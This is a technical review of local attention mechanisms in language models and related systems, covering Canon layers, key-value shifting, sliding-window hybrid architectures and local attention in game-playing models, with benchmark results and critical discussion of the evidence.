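The models did not learn from either kind of sentence to infer a person's child from a statement about that child's parent. This relation is not a strict inverse, because a parent can have several children. In artificial family trees where every parent had one child, a transformer with compositional training got 99% of held-out relations right. Accuracy fell to 63% when parents had a 10% chance of a second child, and to at most 3% when the chance was 75%.

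## Local and global attention in language models

A language model can't work from only its last two observations, because it may need a name or a definition from thousands of words earlier. In February 2026, Liu suggested avoiding this problem by making only some attention heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) local. The local heads could build differential operators, which compare neighbouring moments to give velocity and acceleration. Liu argued for this design but didn't test it.

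Adding a few local heads is a much weaker constraint than the two-position limit. That limit removed the long history, whereas local heads only make recent observations easier to use. The orbit transformer forecast better with the long history, so a mixed model would probably keep using it. Language models are the best place to look for evidence about mixed designs. Local components speed up their learning, but hardly any studies have checked whether those components change the rules the models learn.

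### A layer that mixes neighbouring tokens

Attention searches the whole context even when a token needs only the word before it. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, introduced Canon layers to supply that word directly. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of the same vector and the three before it:

$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i\odot h_{t-i}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, so each coordinate has its own four trainable weights. This operation is a short causal convolution. Canon layers are named after the musical canon, in which several voices play the same melody with a delay. Each transformer block can include Canon layers in four places: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the MLP; and inside the MLP. Attention can still use the whole context.

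Canon weights can be negative, unlike attention weights. If $h_t$ were a planet's position, $w_0=1$ and $w_1=-1$ would give $2h_t-h_{t-1}$, the straight-line part of the Newtonian update. Setting $w_1=-2$, $w_2=1$ and the other two weights to zero would give $h_t-2h_{t-1}+h_{t-2}$, which is roughly the acceleration times $\Delta t^2$. A Canon layer could therefore provide the differential operators that Liu wants, although Allen-Zhu's experiments involve no physical motion.

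For text, the benefit is easiest to see in recall, the induction-head task of predicting B after A B … A. This normally takes two attention layers. The first stores information about A at B's position, and the second finds it when A appears again. A Canon layer stores that information without attention. When Allen-Zhu trained one-layer transformers to copy 500 tokens, the ordinary one needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, while the one with Canon layers worked with 16.

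### Five synthetic tasks

Allen-Zhu compared architectures on artificial data because differences on real text were often no larger than the variation between training runs. In the reasoning tasks, the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

| Task | What the model has to do | Reported gain from Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links through a shuffled list | 2 to 4 times as many links |
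| Brevo | List everything an item depends on, directly or indirectly | About 30% larger problems |
| Capo | Memorise invented biographies after 100 exposures each | 10–15% more information per parameter |
| Mano | Calculate nested expressions modulo 23 | About 30% longer expressions |
| Lano | Write sentences that obey a recursive grammar | Better results on harder grammars |

In Depo, for example, the list might contain 3→7, 2→9, 9→3 and 7→2, and the question might be which number comes three links after 3. The answer is 9. On one version with up to eight links, a standard transformer answered almost no four-link questions correctly, while the same transformer with Canon layers answered more than half of the eight-link questions correctly. In a harder version, each link took 10 to 14 tokens to write, and the model with Canon layers still followed 16 links with high accuracy. Allen-Zhu stresses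 that such links are far longer than a Canon layer's four-token window, but four Canon layers in a single block can together reach 12 tokens back, which makes the length less of an obstacle.

Canon layers save at most one attention layer in simple recall, so the size of their gain on Depo needs another explanation. Putting them only in the first block recovered little of the improvement. In some runs, Canon layers made no difference on questions with one link but a large difference on questions with more links, which suggests that they help the model learn deep computations.

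Allen-Zhu proposes that a model learns the short chains first and then has to revise its early layers to support longer ones. The information needed for a three-link answer may be useless for a two-link answer, so the early layers may not keep it until training on longer chains corrects them. That correction has to reach earlier tokens as well as earlier layers, and Canon layers give it a short path at every level. The learning curves fit this account but don't test it directly, and Allen-Zhu left probes of the networks' internals out of the paper. He also describes the gain as greater efficiency, since an ordinary transformer could eventually reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

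Canon layers also greatly reduced the need for positional encoding, which indicates the order of a transformer's tokens. Transformers without positional encoding scored near zero on these tasks, but adding Canon layers made them about as good as transformers with both Canon layers and positional encoding. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights helped notably, so much of the benefit must come from access to neighbouring tokens, regardless of how the layer learns to combine them.

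### Canon layers at larger scale

Canon layers did not clearly improve a standard transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of real text. Changing the random seed alone could move a benchmark score by several points. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2026) repeated the comparison with better data and at least ten times as many tokens. The table gives the average score over 13 knowledge and common-sense benchmarks, the score on one of them (MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects), and how much less training the Canon model needed to match the standard model's final MMLU score.

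| Parameters and training tokens | Average without → with Canon | MMLU without → with Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

The improvements are small, but in every row the worse of two Canon runs had a higher average than the better of two ordinary runs. The extra layers increase the number of parameters by about 0.15% or less, and an optimised version increases the time per training step by 2.1–3.3%.

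Models with the local layers also had better recall over long distances. In one test, a model had to retrieve one of five people's birth years, which were stated among about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. Canon layers may not account for the whole gain, because Allen-Zhu also restricted rotary positional encoding to a quarter of each head's dimensions. He had earlier found that using less of this encoding helps with longer contexts.

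Even with local mixing, a model seems to need attention to reliably retrieve a particular fact from far back. The study also included linear models, which carry a fixed-size memory instead of rereading the context. With Canon layers, two of the three types beat the transformers on the 13-benchmark average at every size. But when the birth years were spread through 2,000 tokens of other text, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model found the right one 68.2% of the time, while both transformers of that size were above 97%.

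All these results come from one researcher, but other developers have adopted the general idea. Allen-Zhu lists two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin, that now include short convolutions.

### Shifting keys and values

Key-value shifting is close to a stripped-down Canon layer inside attention. The automaton study used a fixed shift to pair each cell with its next state, but in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* training sets the amount of shift. Each attention head combines the keys and values of two neighbouring tokens:

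$$\hat k_t=\alpha_1k_t+\alpha_2k_{t-1},\qquad \hat v_t=\beta_1v_t+\beta_2v_{t-1}.$$

With $\alpha_1=0$, $\alpha_2=1$, $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0$, a query that matches one token retrieves the token after it, as recall requires. The method adds four parameters for each set of keys and values, a total of 512 in a model with 2.9 billion parameters.

After 500 billion training tokens, the shifted model averaged 38.57 on eight benchmarks, compared with 36.45 for an ordinary transformer. With 19 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the shifted model averaged 38.83 and the ordinary one 38.06. This gap of 0.77 points is unconvincing by itself, because each of the larger models was trained only once and the ordinary one gained 1.23 points between its last two checkpoints. The evidence is firmer at 1.5 billion parameters, where the shifted model had the lower training loss in all five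 pairs of runs.

In small tests, the shift made recall much faster to learn but didn't help models memorise which token follows a given pair. Allowing longer shifts, of two or three tokens, did not further improve language modelling.

The trained weights only partly support the idea that better recall explains the gains. In the 2.9-billion-parameter model, 17 of 128 key-value pairs gave more weight to the previous key and the current value, the arrangement for recall. Another 102 took both mainly from the same token. A few recall heads may be enough, but nobody has shown, for example by switching off their shifts after training, that those 17 produce the improvement.

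### Sliding windows in current models

Many current language models use local attention for reasons other than learning local rules. They combine sliding-window layers with a smaller number of global layers that attend to the whole context. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model with 7.39 billion parameters and a context of up to 256,000 tokens. Of its 32 layers, 27 have a window of 128 tokens and five are global. A global layer follows every five local ones, as in Google's Gemma 3 (2025), and the last two layers are local.

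If all 32 layers of ZGCM-1 were global, each would have to keep the keys and values of all 256,000 tokens at full context. Only five layers are global, and the other 27 together keep the keys and values of fewer than 3,500 tokens. If every layer stores the same amount per token, the total is about 16% of what 32 global layers would store. Before the first global layer, information can travel at most 635 tokens through the local attention windows.

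Cost is also the motive in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which warns that very small windows or too few global layers can make a model much worse, especially on long texts. Its remedy is an attention sink, a learned number $b$ in the denominator of the attention weights:

$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(s_{t,j})}{\exp(b)+\sum_i\exp(s_{t,i})},$$

where $s_{t,j}$ is the score for token $j$. Ordinary attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to read something even when its window contains nothing useful. With the sink, the weights can add up to almost zero. The developers found that hybrids with this change matched or beat models in which every layer was global.

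Matching scores show that most layers can do without the full context, but not that the local layers have learned a different kind of rule. The closest evidence comes from *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026), which examined how models process different languages from layer to layer. Models that mix attention with recurrent layers changed abruptly at their full-attention layers, but two sliding-window hybrids, OLMo-3 and Tiny Aya Global, showed no noticeable difference from ordinary transformers. The paper concludes that sliding windows are too weak an inductive bias to cause that kind of reorganisation. Its measures concern languages, so they could have missed a change in how a model represents motion.

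The same study also found that in the hybrids with recurrent layers, the few full-attention layers gave a larger share of their attention to the most recent tokens than attention layers in ordinary transformers did. Labels such as "local" and "global" can therefore be misleading, because a layer intended for distant information can learn to use nearby information.

### Local attention in game-playing models

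De Dios Allegue's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring Attention Mechanisms in Transformers for Data-Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tested local attention on Atari games, a setting closer to physics. De Dios Allegue changed the attention in UniZero, a program that learns to predict a game and uses those predictions to plan its moves. Each version learned from 100,000 steps of play.

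In one version, each token could attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens. In another, every attention head had a bell-shaped mask that favoured tokens at a certain distance, and training adjusted that distance and the mask's width. The table gives the average score over seven runs.

| Game | Full attention | Fixed window | Bell-shaped mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −14.53 | −9.35 | −6.86 |
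| Boxing | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| MsPacman | 643.93 | 624.68 | 928.12 |
| BankHeist | 91.34 | 191.30 | 94.08 |

Both kinds of local attention helped in Pong, which has a short Markov order because a few frames reveal where the ball is going. The program still lost most points, in a game scored from −21 to 21. Neither kind made a significant difference in Boxing, which De Dios Allegue attributes to the opponent, whose strategy shows only over a longer stretch of play.

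The gains in the other two games are uncertain. The thesis reports the best window setting for each game, and the p-values are 0.044 for the fixed window in BankHeist and 0.049 for the bell-shaped mask in MsPacman. A standard correction for eight comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006, and only the fixed window in Pong, at 0.0008, meets that threshold.

These scores measure how well the program plays, and a program can play better without learning the ball's law of motion. The thesis also examines attention patterns. In Boxing, one head attended six tokens back, or three time steps, which matched the delay between pressing the punch button and the glove being fully extended. De Dios Allegue interprets this as a learned delay, but the masks in Boxing started at a distance of six, so training may have left this one unchanged.

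### More computing power or more varied data

The best-known argument against built-in constraints is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision made early progress by building their own understanding of the problem into their programs, but general methods that could use more computing power later overtook those programs. The two-position limit is open to this criticism because Liu and co-authors chose it based on their knowledge of Newton's equation. The automaton transformers that learned, given enough data, to pair states with their outcomes also fit Sutton's pattern.

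Canon layers are a less obvious target. They contain no knowledge of any particular subject, and Sutton's essay counts convolution among the few general ideas that modern vision networks kept. Their advantage in transformers hasn't so far shrunk with scale, as it should if they only helped small models. The savings were 25%, 32% and 28% at the three sizes that Allen-Zhu trained on a trillion tokens. For the simplest linear model, however, the saving fell from 62% to 40% and then 24%. The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, so the trend at the scale of leading commercial models is still unknown.

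Sutton's argument is also about performance, and the orbit transformer's Keplerian solution already predicted familiar orbits better than the Newtonian one. Training on the same orbits with more computing power would favor a more accurate ellipse, and there is no obvious reason it would lead the model to compute forces instead.

General-purpose AI models produced new mathematical results in 2026 without any constraint designed to make them find physical laws. Their success doesn't settle whether models need such constraints to find those laws. A proof starts from definitions and axioms that someone has already stated, and some of the 2026 proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step and reject any that doesn't follow. A model that sees only a planet's positions has to find the premise itself, and the data from undisturbed orbits fit both Kepler's rule and Newton's.

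More varied data could lead a model to learn local rules, and Liu lists this remedy ahead of changes to the architecture. The data would need to include systems where the Keplerian solution of fitting an ellipse fails, such as planets that pull strongly on one another. Adding orbits around a thousand stars of different masses would not help, because those orbits are still ellipses. Even with the right variety, a large model might learn a separate pattern for each kind of system and use its long history to identify which one applies.

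Training data can strongly affect whether language models learn to follow links between facts. Allen-Zhu gave his largest models the birth years of three people, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. After training on a trillion tokens of web text, the 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, with or without Canon layers, and every other model was close to chance. Yet his small transformers, with fewer than 100 million parameters, learned to follow many links when their training data contained chains of every length. He therefore recommends adding such examples early in training.

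That comparison concerns targeted examples, and variety alone may not be enough. Guo and Liu trained automaton models on 131,072 different rules, and the standard transformers among them still failed on many new ones. Liu reports no experiment that adds new kinds of physical system and then probes for forces. Such an experiment could replace more and more of the lone planets with interacting ones, keeping the orbit transformer's full context and the total amount of data fixed, and repeat the force probe at each stage. If the force became easy to read and the model also predicted a kind of system absent from its training, varied data would have served the purpose of the two-position limit without requiring anyone to know the Markov order beforehand.
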